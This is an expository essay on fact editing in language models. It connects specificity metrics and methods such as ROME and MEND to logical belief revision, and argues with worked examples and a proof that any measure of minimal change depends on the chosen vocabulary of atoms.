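# Minimal change in language model editing and its dependence on representation

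## Editing a fact and the idea of the smallest change

Knowledge editing, or model editing, refers to techniques for changing one fact in a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. Such edits are needed because facts change after training ends. Officials leave office and companies release new phones, but the model keeps producing the old answer. People who edit models want to change that answer while changing everything else as little as possible.

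The smallest change is harder to define than it seems. Logicians have studied a closely related problem, called belief revision, since the 1980s, and the results of their best-known measures of change depend on which statements one treats as basic. This dependence may also arise in neural networks, though it is far from obvious what a network's basic statements would be.

### What an edit does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it computes a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for every possible next token $y$, using its weights $\theta$, the millions or billions of numbers set by training. The prompt and the weights together determine these probabilities. The model generates longer text by picking a token, adding it to the prompt and running the computation again. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues,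 2022) reports, for example, that GPT reliably predicts "Seattle" after the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of". One can test whether a model has learned a fact by giving it prompts like this and checking which continuation is most probable.

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris), so that they have something definite to change. An edit is a change to a trained model meant to make it assert one new fact, usually the old triple with a new object, such as (Eiffel Tower, city, Rome). Many methods alter the weights. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a sentence stating the new fact, while ROME (Meng and colleagues) computes a single correction to one weight matrix in the middle of the network. Other methods leave the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt, with worked examples of what should and should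 not change. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach.

Testers usually split success into three parts, and the definitions in Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, and in Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, are close to identical. Reliability is the share of edits for which the model now gives the new object in reply to the edit's own prompt. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, which many papers call locality, is the degree to which unrelated answers stay as they were. If $f_0$ is the original model, $f_1$ the edited one and $O$ a set of unrelated prompts, then

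$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\left|\{x \in O : f_1(x) = f_0(x)\}\right|}{|O|}.$$

Note that the old answer need not be true. Specificity rewards an edited model for repeating the original model's mistakes.

The definition depends heavily on what "unrelated" means. A question whose answer follows from the new fact should get a new answer. Ren and colleagues score such questions separately, as portability, while Wang and colleagues count them under generality. Both approaches require someone to decide which facts should change with the edit and which should stay the same.

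An experiment by Meng and colleagues shows an example of what can go wrong near that line. They edited GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to insert the false fact that Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine. Before the edit, the model generated text describing another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. After an edit with MEND, a method in which a second network predicts the weight changes, the generated text placed Millikan in medicine too. After an edit with ROME, it still placed him in astronomy.

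The choice of unrelated prompts can hide this kind of damage. On zsRE, a question set where the unrelated fact can come from almost anywhere, plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's specificity score only slightly, from 24.2 to 23.2 percent. Meng and colleagues then built CounterFact, which tests neighbouring subjects, meaning others for which the old object is the right answer. There, fine-tuning lowered the score from 78.1 to 40.4 percent. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since zsRE requires the correct answer and CounterFact requires only that the old object stay likelier than the new one, but this difference is unlikely to explain why the drop was so much larger on CounterFact.

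Specificity is still a weak point of weight editing. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct. An existing fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF, scored 99.77 percent for reliability and 1.87 percent for specificity. Their own method, which penalises shifts in the output probabilities, raised specificity to 44.75 percent with almost the same reliability, so more than half of what should have stayed the same still changed. Ren and colleagues found that weight edits consistently damage a model's core abilities, and that a simple baseline that looks facts up in an external store did better in every condition they tried.

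### Belief revision and minimal change

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, introduces the logicians' problem with a database of four statements: all European swans are white; the bird in the trap is a swan; the bird comes from Sweden; Sweden is part of Europe. It follows that the bird is white. Then the bird turns out to be black. At least one of the four statements must be dropped, and logic does not determine which. After choosing one, we must still decide which of its consequences to keep. Someone who drops "all European swans are white" can still keep "all European swans except the one in the trap are white", which the dropped statement implied.

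Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out the standard theory of such changes, known by their initials as AGM, in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors the logic of conditional sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) sets out the few notions needed here. Atoms are a finite list of propositions treated as basic, from which all others are built with "and", "or" and "not". A world assigns true or false to every atom, so $n$ atoms give $2^n$ worlds. A belief set is everything an agent accepts, and it is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it includes everything that follows from it. It can also be represented as the set of worlds the agent leaves open,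 which shrinks with each further belief. For example, the two atoms "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the Louvre is in Paris" give four worlds, and an agent who accepts only that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris leaves two of them open.

To revise a belief set $K$ is to change it so that it includes a new sentence $\varphi$ and stays consistent. Logicians write the result as $K * \varphi$. The idea behind the theory, in Gärdenfors's words, is that "we want to retain as much as possible from our old beliefs". Eight postulates are meant to capture this idea. The first three require that the result be a belief set, that it contain $\varphi$, and that it be consistent unless $\varphi$ contradicts itself. Another requires that logically equivalent sentences lead to the same result. Two more together require that if $\varphi$ conflicts with nothing in $K$, the agent adds $\varphi$ with its consequences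 and drops nothing. The last two extend this rule to conjunctions. Revising by "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" must give the same result as revising by $\varphi$ and then adding $\psi$, provided that $\psi$ does not conflict with $K * \varphi$.

When the new sentence is consistent with the old beliefs, the postulates fully determine the result: the agent keeps exactly those open worlds in which $\varphi$ is true. When the new sentence contradicts them, as in an edit that replaces Paris with Rome, the postulates constrain the result very little. In full-meet revision, an agent that meets a contradiction discards every belief except the new sentence and what follows from it. Aravanis points out that this satisfies all eight postulates, although critics have long found its results implausible. An agent could learn that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, forget everything that doesn't follow from that, and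 still satisfy the postulates. They also allow the opposite extreme, in which the agent ends up with a firm opinion on every question, including those that were open before.

A theorem of Katsuno and Mendelzon, which Aravanis restates, shows exactly what is missing. A revision rule satisfies the eight postulates if and only if, for each belief set $K$, there is a ranking $\preceq_K$ of all the worlds, with ties allowed, that places the worlds left open by $K$ at the bottom and satisfies

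$$[K * \varphi] = \min([\varphi], \preceq_K).$$

Here $[\varphi]$ stands for the worlds in which $\varphi$ is true, and the agent moves to the lowest-ranked of them. The formula gives the agent who forgets everything if all the worlds outside $K$ tie, and the agent who has an opinion on everything if no two of them tie. Any sensible revision lies between these extremes, but the postulates do not determine where.

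Gärdenfors thinks it would be a mistake to expect logic alone to settle a revision. He concedes that the loss of information is difficult to quantify, and prefers to rank beliefs by how firmly the agent holds on to them, but this leaves open where the ranking comes from. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, observe that the theory requires such preferences but gives limited guidance on where to get them. One attractive alternative is to compare the worlds themselves, either by how many atoms change truth value between them, as Dalal proposed, or by which atoms change, as Satoh did.

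Changing as little as possible may also not be a good policy at all. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) discusses a very conservative method that, after each observation, moves the most plausible worlds compatible with it to the front of the ranking and leaves the rest of the order alone. Suppose there are three worlds, one where an agent can observe only $p$, one where it can observe only $q$, and one where it can observe both. An agent that initially ranks the third world as least plausible, and then sees $p$ and $q$ alternately, will switch between the first two forever, although the two observations together rule both of them out. A cruder method that deletes every world in conflict with an observation finds the right one. However, Baccini and colleagues also prove that minimal revision succeeds on wide classes of problems, and someone who wants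 to correct one fact about the Eiffel Tower is not trying to identify the true world from a stream of data.

### One new fact, several worlds

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) write in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that model editing is "essentially belief revision", because both aim to take in new information while keeping the whole consistent, and so it inherits the old difficulties of belief revision. AGM deals in full belief, whereas a language model gives probabilities, and nothing guarantees that a model's answers are consistent to begin with. But the difficulty of choosing among worlds remains even without AGM's idealisations.

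In their example, an agent learns from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both may be American, both may be Canadian, or both may come from somewhere else. Suppose for simplicity that only the first two countries are possible, and take as atoms "Obama is American" and "Trudeau is American". The agent starts out in the world where the first is true and the second false. Two worlds fit the news, one where Trudeau has become American and one where Obama has become Canadian. Each differs from the starting world by one flipped atom, so counting flips gives a tie.

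A logician can leave a tie unresolved by treating both worlds as possible, but an edited language model still has to return some probability for "American" after the words "Obama's nationality is". Hase and colleagues say it is unclear what that probability should be. The specificity test doesn't resolve the tie either. If the tester counts Obama's nationality among the unrelated facts that must not change, then Trudeau's has to change, and the tester has already made the choice that the test was supposed to check.

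Editors normally supply the new object, which avoids some of these cases but not all. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit that only denies a fact leaves open what should replace it. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other places to live and little reason to prefer one. Even (Eiffel Tower, city, Rome), which does supply a new object, leaves open whether someone moved the tower or Gustave Eiffel built it in Rome, and much of French history would differ between the two.

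The tie between Obama and Trudeau also depended on somebody's choice of two atoms. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how much such a choice of basic items can matter. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy, and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are the same. Both then learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Each gives up one basic belief and keeps the other, so Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, while Bob concludes that she will not.

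Researchers can measure the size of an edit to a network in three ways. They can count the facts on which the edited and original models differ, as in the specificity tests. They can compare the two models' next-token probabilities over a collection of prompts, as Jeong and colleagues do during training. Or they can measure how far the weights have moved, as in the constrained fine-tuning that Meng and colleagues used for comparison, which caps the change in any single weight. An instruction to make the smallest change is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the measure and the basic items it applies to.

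## Dalal's and Satoh's measures of change

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, and Ken Satoh, in the same year, proposed rules for choosing among worlds that need only the agent's beliefs, the new sentence and a list of atoms. Without such rules, someone would in principle have to provide a separate ranking of the $2^n$ worlds for each of the $2^{2^n}$ belief sets that $n$ atoms give, as Peppas, Williams and Antoniou (2024) point out in *Revision Operators with Compact Representations*. With three atoms, that means ranking eight worlds for each of 256 belief sets.

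### Counting flips and comparing sets of flips

Dalal starts from the idea that the smallest change to a world is a change in the truth value of a single atom, or a flip. For two worlds $v$ and $w$, let $\mathrm{Diff}(v,w)$ be the set of atoms on which they disagree. The Dalal distance from a belief set $K$ to a world $w$ is the smallest number of atoms on which $w$ differs from any world that $K$ leaves open:

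$$d(K,w)=\min_{v\in[K]}\,|\mathrm{Diff}(v,w)|.$$

When the agent learns $\varphi$, it moves to the worlds in $[\varphi]$ that have the smallest distance. Dalal describes this as a widening search. The search starts with the collection of worlds the agent leaves open, and repeatedly adds every world one flip away until the collection contains at least one world where $\varphi$ is true. The result is every world in the collection where $\varphi$ is true.

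Satoh's measure does without numbers. One change is smaller than another if its flipped atoms are a proper subset of the other's. Flipping $a$ is therefore a smaller change than flipping $a$ and $b$, but neither smaller nor larger than flipping $b$ and $c$. Creignou, Papini and colleagues (2012), in *Belief revision within fragments of propositional logic*, define the rule by first collecting the differences between every old world and every world that satisfies the new sentence, and then picking out the sets that have no proper subset in the collection:

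$$\Delta_{\min}(K,\varphi)=\min_{\subseteq}\{\mathrm{Diff}(v,w) : v\in[K],\ w\in[\varphi]\}.$$

The agent leaves open each world in $[\varphi]$ that it can reach from some old world by flipping exactly one of these minimal sets.

We can apply both rules by hand. Suppose an agent accepts $a$, $b$ and $c$, which leaves only one possible world, and then learns "not $a$, or neither $b$ nor $c$". Five of the eight worlds satisfy the new sentence.

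| World | Flipped atoms | Number of flips | Dalal | Satoh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ false, $b$ true, $c$ true | $a$ | 1 | open | open |
| $a$ false, $b$ true, $c$ false | $a, c$ | 2 | excluded | excluded |
| $a$ false, $b$ false, $c$ true | $a, b$ | 2 | excluded | excluded |
| $a$ false, $b$ false, $c$ false | $a, b, c$ | 3 | excluded | excluded |
| $a$ true, $b$ false, $c$ false | $b, c$ | 2 | excluded | open |

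The rules disagree only about the last world. Under Dalal's rule, the agent gives up $a$ and keeps $b$ and $c$. Under Satoh's rule, it believes only that $b$ and $c$ have the same truth value and $a$ has the opposite one.

Satoh's rule leaves open every world that Dalal's does, because a set with the fewest members can't have a proper subset in the collection. Dalal's rule therefore always preserves at least as many of the old beliefs. This isn't always an advantage. Dalal considers a faulty device with two possible diagnoses: either component $b$ has failed, or $c$, $d$ and $e$ have. Counting gives only the first, whereas Raymond Reiter's theory of diagnosis gives both. An engineer might well want both, since $c$, $d$ and $e$ could share a power supply and fail together.

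Peppas and colleagues describe Dalal's rule as resting on a "silent assumption" that all atoms have the same epistemic value. An example in Delgrande's *Preliminary Considerations on the Modelling of Belief Change Operators by Metric Spaces* makes this look doubtful. A world in which a cat sits one centimetre further to the side is much more like ours than one in which the cat levitates one centimetre above the ground. With suitable atoms, each differs from ours by one flip. Peppas and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the user rank the atoms by importance. Their rule still compares the number of flips first and uses importance to break ties.

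### Which postulates the two rules satisfy

In 1991, Katsuno and Mendelzon restated the eight AGM postulates as six and tested several existing rules against them. Dalal's rule satisfies all six, while Satoh's fails only the sixth, which corresponds to the last of the original eight. According to Peppas and colleagues, Dalal's is the only one of the few well-known ready-made rules that satisfies all the postulates.

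The postulate that Satoh's rule fails requires an agent that learns two compatible things at once to believe at least as much as one that learns them in turn. Delgrande and Schaub's *A Consistency-Based Approach for Belief Change* repeats a counterexample from Katsuno and Mendelzon that uses four atoms, but the three atoms above are enough for one.

The agent who accepts $a$, $b$ and $c$ first learns that at least one of $a$ and $b$ is false. Satoh's rule leaves two worlds open, one where only $a$ has flipped and one where only $b$ has. The agent then learns "not $a$, or neither $b$ nor $c$". This excludes the second world, since $c$ is still true there, and the agent concludes that $a$ is false while $b$ and $c$ are true. The second sentence implies the first, so learning both at once is the same as learning the second alone, which leaves two worlds open, as the table shows. The agent therefore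 believes less after learning the sentences together than after learning them in turn.

This happens because inclusion does not give a ranking. Flipping $a$ is incomparable with flipping $b$, and also with flipping $b$ and $c$ together. If we treated incomparable changes as tied, flipping $b$ would tie with flipping $b$ and $c$, even though it is the smaller change. Katsuno and Mendelzon's theorem requires a ranking in which any two worlds are comparable, and no such ranking reproduces Satoh's choices. Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999), in *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision*, exclude a similar rule by Alexander Borgida from their general theory of distances for the same reason.

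This point alone is not enough to decide between the rules. Creignou and colleagues call the last two postulates the most controversial. Schwind and Inoue (2015), in *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision*, observe that every rule based on a distance between worlds satisfies all of the postulates, so satisfying them is not much of an achievement. One such distance is 1 between any two different worlds, and it yields full-meet revision. In their example, an agent believes $p$, $q$ and "not $r$", and then learns $r$. With that distance the agent is left with only $r$, while with Dalal's it also keeps $p$ and $q$. Dalal's rule is useful because it counts the atoms on which worlds differ.

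### The Tower and the Louvre

Let $t$ be "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", $l$ be "the Louvre is in Paris", and $c$ be "either both buildings are in Paris or neither is". An agent believes $t$ and $l$, and therefore $c$. It then learns that $t$ is false. This leaves two possible worlds, one where the Louvre is still in Paris and one where it is not.

Someone who takes $t$ and $l$ as atoms can define $c$ from them. Someone who starts with $t$ and $c$ can equally well define $l$, as "$t$ and $c$ have the same truth value". Each vocabulary can express everything the other can, and such a redescription of the same worlds is a translation. Here are the flips that lead to each of the two worlds:

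| World after the news | Flips with atoms $t$ and $l$ | Flips with atoms $t$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tower not in Paris, Louvre in Paris | $t$ (one flip) | $t, c$ (two flips) |
| Neither in Paris | $t, l$ (two flips) | $t$ (one flip) |

With atoms $t$ and $l$, Dalal's rule selects the first world because it changes one atom and the second changes two, so the agent still believes that the Louvre is in Paris. With atoms $t$ and $c$, these counts are reversed, so the rule selects the second world and the agent concludes that the Louvre is not in Paris. The agent's initial beliefs and the news are the same in both cases.

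Satoh's measure reverses in the same way. In the first vocabulary $\{t\}$ is a proper subset of $\{t,l\}$, so the Louvre stays, and in the second $\{t\}$ is a proper subset of $\{t,c\}$, so the Louvre goes. Making some atoms more important than others doesn't help either. The rule of Peppas and colleagues compares changes by number of flips before importance, so it gives the same two answers. *Belief Base Revision as a Binary Operation on Implicant Sets* (Schwind, 2012) proposes a rule that weights atoms and their negations and minimises the total weight of what changes. As long as every weight is positive, flipping $t$ alone has a lower total weight than flipping $t$ and something else.

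A third vocabulary has $l$ and $c$ as atoms and defines $t$ as "$l$ and $c$ have the same truth value". The world with the Louvre in Paris then flips only $c$, and the world without it flips only $l$. Both rules leave both worlds open, so the agent no longer has any opinion about whether the Louvre is in Paris. The AGM postulates permit exactly three results here. The agent can still believe the Louvre is in Paris, believe it is not, or suspend judgement. Either rule can produce any of these results, depending on which atoms we choose.

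When the news is consistent with the old beliefs, the result does not depend on the choice of atoms, because the postulates already determine it. An agent who believed $t$ but had no opinion about the Louvre would also end up with no opinion about it in all three vocabularies. The choice of atoms can change the result when the news contradicts what the agent believes and the agent has other beliefs to lose, as is usually the case when a language model is edited.

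Neither rule favors $l$ over $c$ as an atom, because both work with any list of atoms that distinguishes the worlds. Most people will still feel that $l$ is natural and $c$ is contrived, and they may be right, but the rules don't include that distinction. The philosopher David Miller used a weather example to raise the same difficulty for measures of how close a theory is to the truth.

Delgrande and Schaub define a revision rule by a different route and prove that it always agrees with Satoh's. Their definition makes it easier to see how the choice of vocabulary affects the result. The rule first rewrites the old beliefs with a fresh copy of each atom, so that "$t$ and $l$" becomes "$t'$ and $l'$". The old beliefs then share no atoms with the news and cannot contradict it. Next, the rule adds as many statements of the form "$t$ if and only if $t'$" as it can without creating a contradiction.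 In the first vocabulary, it cannot add the statement linking $t$ to $t'$, but it can add the one linking $l$ to $l'$, which preserves the old belief about the Louvre. In the second vocabulary, $l$ is not an atom, so the rule has no such statement to add. It instead links $c$ to $c'$, which keeps $c$ true, and since $t$ is now false, $l$ must be false too.

Delgrande and Schaub accept this consequence. They think that a language has "implicit inductive commitments", which show in the choice of atoms, and that it is not unnatural for the result to change when the language does. This is a fair defence where someone has chosen the atoms carefully for a particular subject, but it offers no method for choosing them.

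### Syntax and vocabulary

This problem is different from dependence on syntax, or how the agent writes its beliefs down. Neither rule depends on syntax. Dalal lists the "irrelevance of syntax" among the principles that a revision should respect, which means that logically equivalent beliefs, revised by logically equivalent sentences, must give equivalent results.

In Dalal's example, a database contains $a$ and $b$, then receives the information that at least one of them is false. Dalal's rule and Satoh's both give the result that exactly one is false, whether the database stores $a$ and $b$ as two entries, as the single entry "$a$ and $b$", or as all three sentences. Two earlier methods, one by Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi and the other by Matthew Ginsberg, give results that depend on how the sentences are stored. With two separate entries, they also give the result that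 exactly one is false, but with the single joined entry, they keep only the new information.

Abe and Bob, who had the same beliefs about the steel subsidy but stored them differently, show the same contrast. If the atoms are "the party will support the subsidy" and "Smith will vote for it", then on learning that the party will not support it, both men must still expect Smith to vote for it. This is because Dalal's and Satoh's rules use only the worlds each man leaves open, and these are the same. Bob can't get his own conclusion back by writing "Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it". Similarly, someone who writes the beliefs about Paris as "$t$, and $t$ if and only if $l$" will still believe the Louvre is in Paris if the atoms are $t$ and $l$, and will give up that belief only if "$t$ if and only if $l$" is itself an atom.

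Some logicians think that a rule should treat Abe and Bob differently. *Minimal Change in Modal Logic S5* (Aguilera-Ventura, Ben-Naim and Herzig, 2025) presents the standard example, which compares an agent who believes $p$ and $q$ with one who believes $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$". The two sets of beliefs are equivalent in classical logic. But if $q$ turns out to be false, one might expect the first agent to keep $p$ and the second to give it up. Dalal's rule makes both keep $p$ and drop the conditional.

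This has awkward results for anyone who trusts generalisations more than particular facts. Papini (2000), in *Knowledge-base revision*, describes an agent who believes that Lea is young and single, and that if she is young and single she has no children. The agent then learns that she has children. Papini lists several possible responses, including giving up the belief that Lea is young or that she is single. If the atoms are Lea's being young, being single and having no children, Dalal's rule and Satoh's both change the truth value of only the last. The agent still believes that she is young and single but gives up the generalisation, whose loss adds nothing to the measured change because it is not an atom.

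Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues answer the objection by making the language richer. They replace "if $p$ then $q$" with "necessarily, if $p$ then $q$", which means more than that $p$ and $q$ both happen to be true. The two agents now have different beliefs, so a rule can treat them differently without depending on syntax. When they learn that $q$ is false, the first agent keeps $p$ and the second gives it up.

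The list of atoms still matters in their system, and in one respect it matters more than it does under Dalal's and Satoh's rules. Consider an agent who believes that $p$ is necessarily false and then learns that it is necessarily true. If $p$ is the only atom, the agent accepts only the new information. If the list also contains an unrelated atom $q$, the agent also concludes that $q$ is either necessarily true or necessarily false, though $q$ appears in neither its old beliefs nor the new information. Under Dalal's and Satoh's rules, adding an atom that appears in neither the old beliefs nor the new sentence doesn't change the results. They change only when atoms are replaced, as when $c$ replaces $l$.

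Dalal also wanted revision not to depend on "the accidents of naming propositions". Exchanging the names of atoms throughout the old beliefs and the news should only exchange those names in the result. Counting flips satisfies this condition, since the count doesn't depend on the names. But the condition also guarantees trouble in the Louvre example, because in both vocabularies the agent believes two atoms and learns that the first is false. A rule that satisfies the condition and keeps the second atom in one vocabulary has to keep it in the other, where it stands for a different proposition.

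## The cost of ignoring the vocabulary

The choice of atoms can decide whether the Louvre stays in Paris. Full-meet revision gives the same result whichever atoms we choose, but when the new sentence contradicts an agent's old beliefs, the agent keeps only the new sentence. Any rule that keeps more of the old beliefs has to use something besides those beliefs and the new sentence.

There are good reasons to want a rule of this kind. *Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) studies how a committee should combine its members' opinions, and adapts an example from the German parliament's 1991 debate about leaving Bonn for Berlin. Three people must decide whether to move the parliament and the government. The first wants to move both, the second only the parliament and the third only the government. If they vote on each institution separately, both motions pass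 by two to one, and both institutions move. But the real parliament also considered a motion that the two should stay in the same city. If the committee votes on moving the parliament and on keeping the two together, the first motion passes and the second gets only the first member's vote, so the parliament moves and the government stays in Bonn.

Nobody changed their mind between the two votes, so whoever chooses the motions can choose the outcome. Cariani and colleagues give this as one reason for wanting a procedure that doesn't depend on which motions are chosen. A parliament debated "the two institutions are in the same city", which has the same form as the more contrived-sounding "either both buildings are in Paris or neither is".

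### Translations as permutations of worlds

We need to define "the same result in every vocabulary" exactly. In the Louvre example, each vocabulary labels a world by the truth values of two atoms. The first vocabulary uses $t$ (the Tower is in Paris) and $l$ (the Louvre is in Paris). The second uses $t$ and $c$ (either both are in Paris or neither is).

| World | Label with atoms $t$ and $l$ | Label with atoms $t$ and $c$ |
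|---|---|---|
| Both in Paris | true, true | true, true |
| Only the Tower in Paris | true, false | true, false |
| Only the Louvre in Paris | false, true | false, false |
| Neither in Paris | false, false | false, true |

The translation leaves the first two labels in place and swaps the last two. It is a permutation, meaning that it gives every world exactly one label and uses every label once.

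Cariani and colleagues prove that translations and permutations always match in this way. They define a translation as a mapping that replaces each atom with a sentence, leaves "and", "or" and "not" unchanged, and preserves what follows from what in both directions. Each translation corresponds to exactly one permutation of the worlds, and each permutation corresponds to one translation, up to the choice between logically equivalent sentences. To find that translation, one can take the worlds where an atom is true, apply the permutation to them, and replace the atom with a sentence that is true in exactly the resulting worlds. Such a sentence always exists if there are finitely many atoms.

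This lets us count vocabularies. With $n$ atoms there are $2^n$ worlds and $(2^n)!$ permutations, but some of them make no difference to Dalal's or Satoh's measure. We can list the atoms in another order, or replace "the Louvre is in Paris" with "the Louvre is not in Paris", and the same number of atoms will flip between any two worlds. There are $n!$ orders and $2^n$ ways to choose which atoms to negate, which gives $2^n\,n!$ harmless permutations. No other permutation preserves all the numbers of flips. Once we know where a permutation sends one world and the $n$ worlds one flip away from it, those numbers determine where it sends the rest. The number of really different vocabularies is therefore

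$$\frac{(2^n)!}{2^n\,n!}.$$

| Atoms | Worlds | Permutations | Permutations that preserve flips | Different vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 48 | 840 |
| 4 | 16 | about 20.9 trillion | 384 | about 54.5 billion |

With two atoms, we can picture the worlds as the corners of a square, where each side joins two worlds that differ in one atom. The eight harmless permutations are the square's rotations and reflections, and the 48 for three atoms are those of a cube. The Louvre example used all three different vocabularies for two atoms: $t$ with $l$, $t$ with $c$, and $l$ with $c$.

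### Why an invariant rule forgets everything

A revision rule takes the worlds $[K]$ that the agent leaves open and the worlds $[\varphi]$ where the new sentence is true, and returns some of the worlds in $[\varphi]$. It is the same in every vocabulary if, for every permutation $\pi$,

$$[\pi(K) * \pi(\varphi)] = \pi([K * \varphi]).$$

In words, we get the same result whether we translate the beliefs and the news before revising, or revise first and translate the result.

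Suppose that $K$ and $\varphi$ conflict. Let $u$ and $v$ be any two worlds in which $\varphi$ is true, and let $\pi$ be the permutation that swaps them and fixes every other world.

1. Because $K$ and $\varphi$ conflict, $\varphi$ is false in every world that $K$ leaves open. Neither $u$ nor $v$ is one of those worlds, so the exchange leaves $[K]$ unchanged.
2. Both $u$ and $v$ belong to $[\varphi]$, and exchanging two members of a set gives the same set. So $[\varphi]$ is unchanged too.
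3. The rule has the same inputs before and after the exchange, and so it must return the same worlds. The equation above then becomes $[K*\varphi]=\pi([K*\varphi])$.
4. If the result contained $u$ but not $v$, the exchange would turn it into a set that contains $v$ but not $u$, which contradicts step 3. The result therefore contains both worlds or neither.
5. This is true of every pair of worlds in $[\varphi]$, so the result contains all of them or none. It can't be empty, because the agent has to stay consistent. Hence $[K*\varphi]=[\varphi]$.

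In the Louvre example, $u$ and $v$ are the two worlds where the Tower is not in Paris, and the exchange is the translation from $t$ and $l$ to $t$ and $c$. Dalal's rule picks a different world in each vocabulary. A rule whose choice can't depend on the vocabulary has to leave both worlds open.

The proof uses very little of AGM theory. It assumes that the agent accepts the new sentence, that the agent stays consistent, and that the result depends only on which worlds are open, not on how the agent writes its beliefs down. It doesn't use the two controversial postulates about conjunctions, so dropping them, as Satoh's rule drops one, doesn't avoid its conclusion.

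Using a different ranking of worlds for each belief set does not help either. Lehmann and colleagues observe that the AGM postulates allow this, since the postulates do not constrain how the revisions of different belief sets are related. But the exchange in the proof never changes the belief set, so the argument applies to each one separately.

If $\varphi$ is consistent with $K$, the same argument applies separately to the worlds in $[\varphi]$ that the agent leaves open and to those it has excluded. An invariant rule must keep all or none of each group. The postulates then require the agent to keep exactly the open ones, so full-meet revision is the only rule that satisfies both the postulates and invariance.

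Ignoring the vocabulary can make an agent lose nearly all its opinions when it corrects one. Suppose an agent has a definite opinion on each of 20 atoms, which leaves one world open, and then learns that it was wrong about one of them. Dalal's rule changes that opinion and keeps the other 19, so one world is still open. Full-meet revision leaves open all 524,288 worlds in which the new sentence is true, so the agent no longer has an opinion on any of the other 19 atoms.

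### The drastic distance

Full-meet revision uses the drastic distance, which is 1 between any two different worlds. Cariani and colleagues prove that only this distance and its constant multiples are the same in every vocabulary. For any two pairs of different worlds, $(v, w)$ and $(x, y)$, some permutation of the worlds sends $v$ to $x$ and $w$ to $y$, so an invariant distance must be the same for both pairs.

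We can also reach the drastic distance by counting. To avoid favouring any particular atoms, we could count every proposition on which two worlds disagree, including $t$, $l$, $c$ and all the others. Each proposition corresponds to a set of worlds, so two atoms give 16 propositions if we count logically equivalent sentences once. Any two different worlds disagree on exactly eight of them. With three atoms, they disagree on 128 out of 256.

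The share of propositions on which $v$ and $w$ disagree is always one half. If they agree on a proposition, changing its truth value in $v$ alone gives a proposition on which they disagree, and this pairs off all the propositions. So if we count every proposition, all changes are the same size. Dalal's count distinguishes small changes from large ones only because it leaves most propositions out.

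Committees face a version of the same problem. Cariani and colleagues use the same exchange of two worlds to show that, if there are enough atoms for the number of members, an invariant procedure that always reaches a complete verdict must return one member's verdict, never a compromise that none of them held. They think the requirement of a complete verdict is at fault, and show that a committee that may leave questions undecided has reasonable invariant procedures, such as returning the most popular verdict or all those tied for first place. Indecision may be acceptable for a committee, but an agent that has just learned one fact about the Eiffel Tower has much less reason to become undecided about everything else.

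### What else a rule can use

The proof applies only to rules that take just the belief set and the new sentence as inputs. A rule can keep more beliefs if it also has a plausibility ordering of the worlds, a prior probability for each world, or a vocabulary whose atoms it counts. The agent's history could also serve this purpose. Lehmann and colleagues note that it is reasonable to let past revisions influence later ones, although their own theory uses only belief sets.

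To see how this avoids the result, suppose that the agent ranks $u$ as more plausible than $v$. Exchanging the two worlds now exchanges their places in the ranking as well. The inputs are no longer the same before and after the exchange, so step 3 fails. In fact, choosing the most plausible worlds in which $\varphi$ is true gives the same result in every vocabulary, as long as we translate the ranking together with the beliefs:

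$$\min(\pi([\varphi]),\pi(\preceq_K))=\pi(\min([\varphi],\preceq_K)).$$

Dalal's rule can be made invariant in the same way. We could tell an agent to count changes in whether the Tower is in Paris and whether the Louvre is in Paris, whatever language it uses. An agent whose atoms are $t$ and $c$ would then count changes in $t$ and in "$t$ and $c$ have the same truth value", and would keep its belief about the Louvre. But this works only because somebody has specified which two propositions to count. Cariani and colleagues discuss a similar reply in the debate about how close a theory is to the truth, where some philosophers would let the measure change with the language. They think the reply's plausibility depends on whether anyone can justify a specific measure of this kind.

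Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, reach a similar result for probabilities. Suppose we know nothing about whether an object is colourful. The maximum entropy method, which chooses the most even distribution that the information allows, gives a probability of 1/2 if "colourful" is the only proposition in the language. If the language instead has "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them is true, the probability is 7/8, because only one of the eight possible worlds has none of the three colours.

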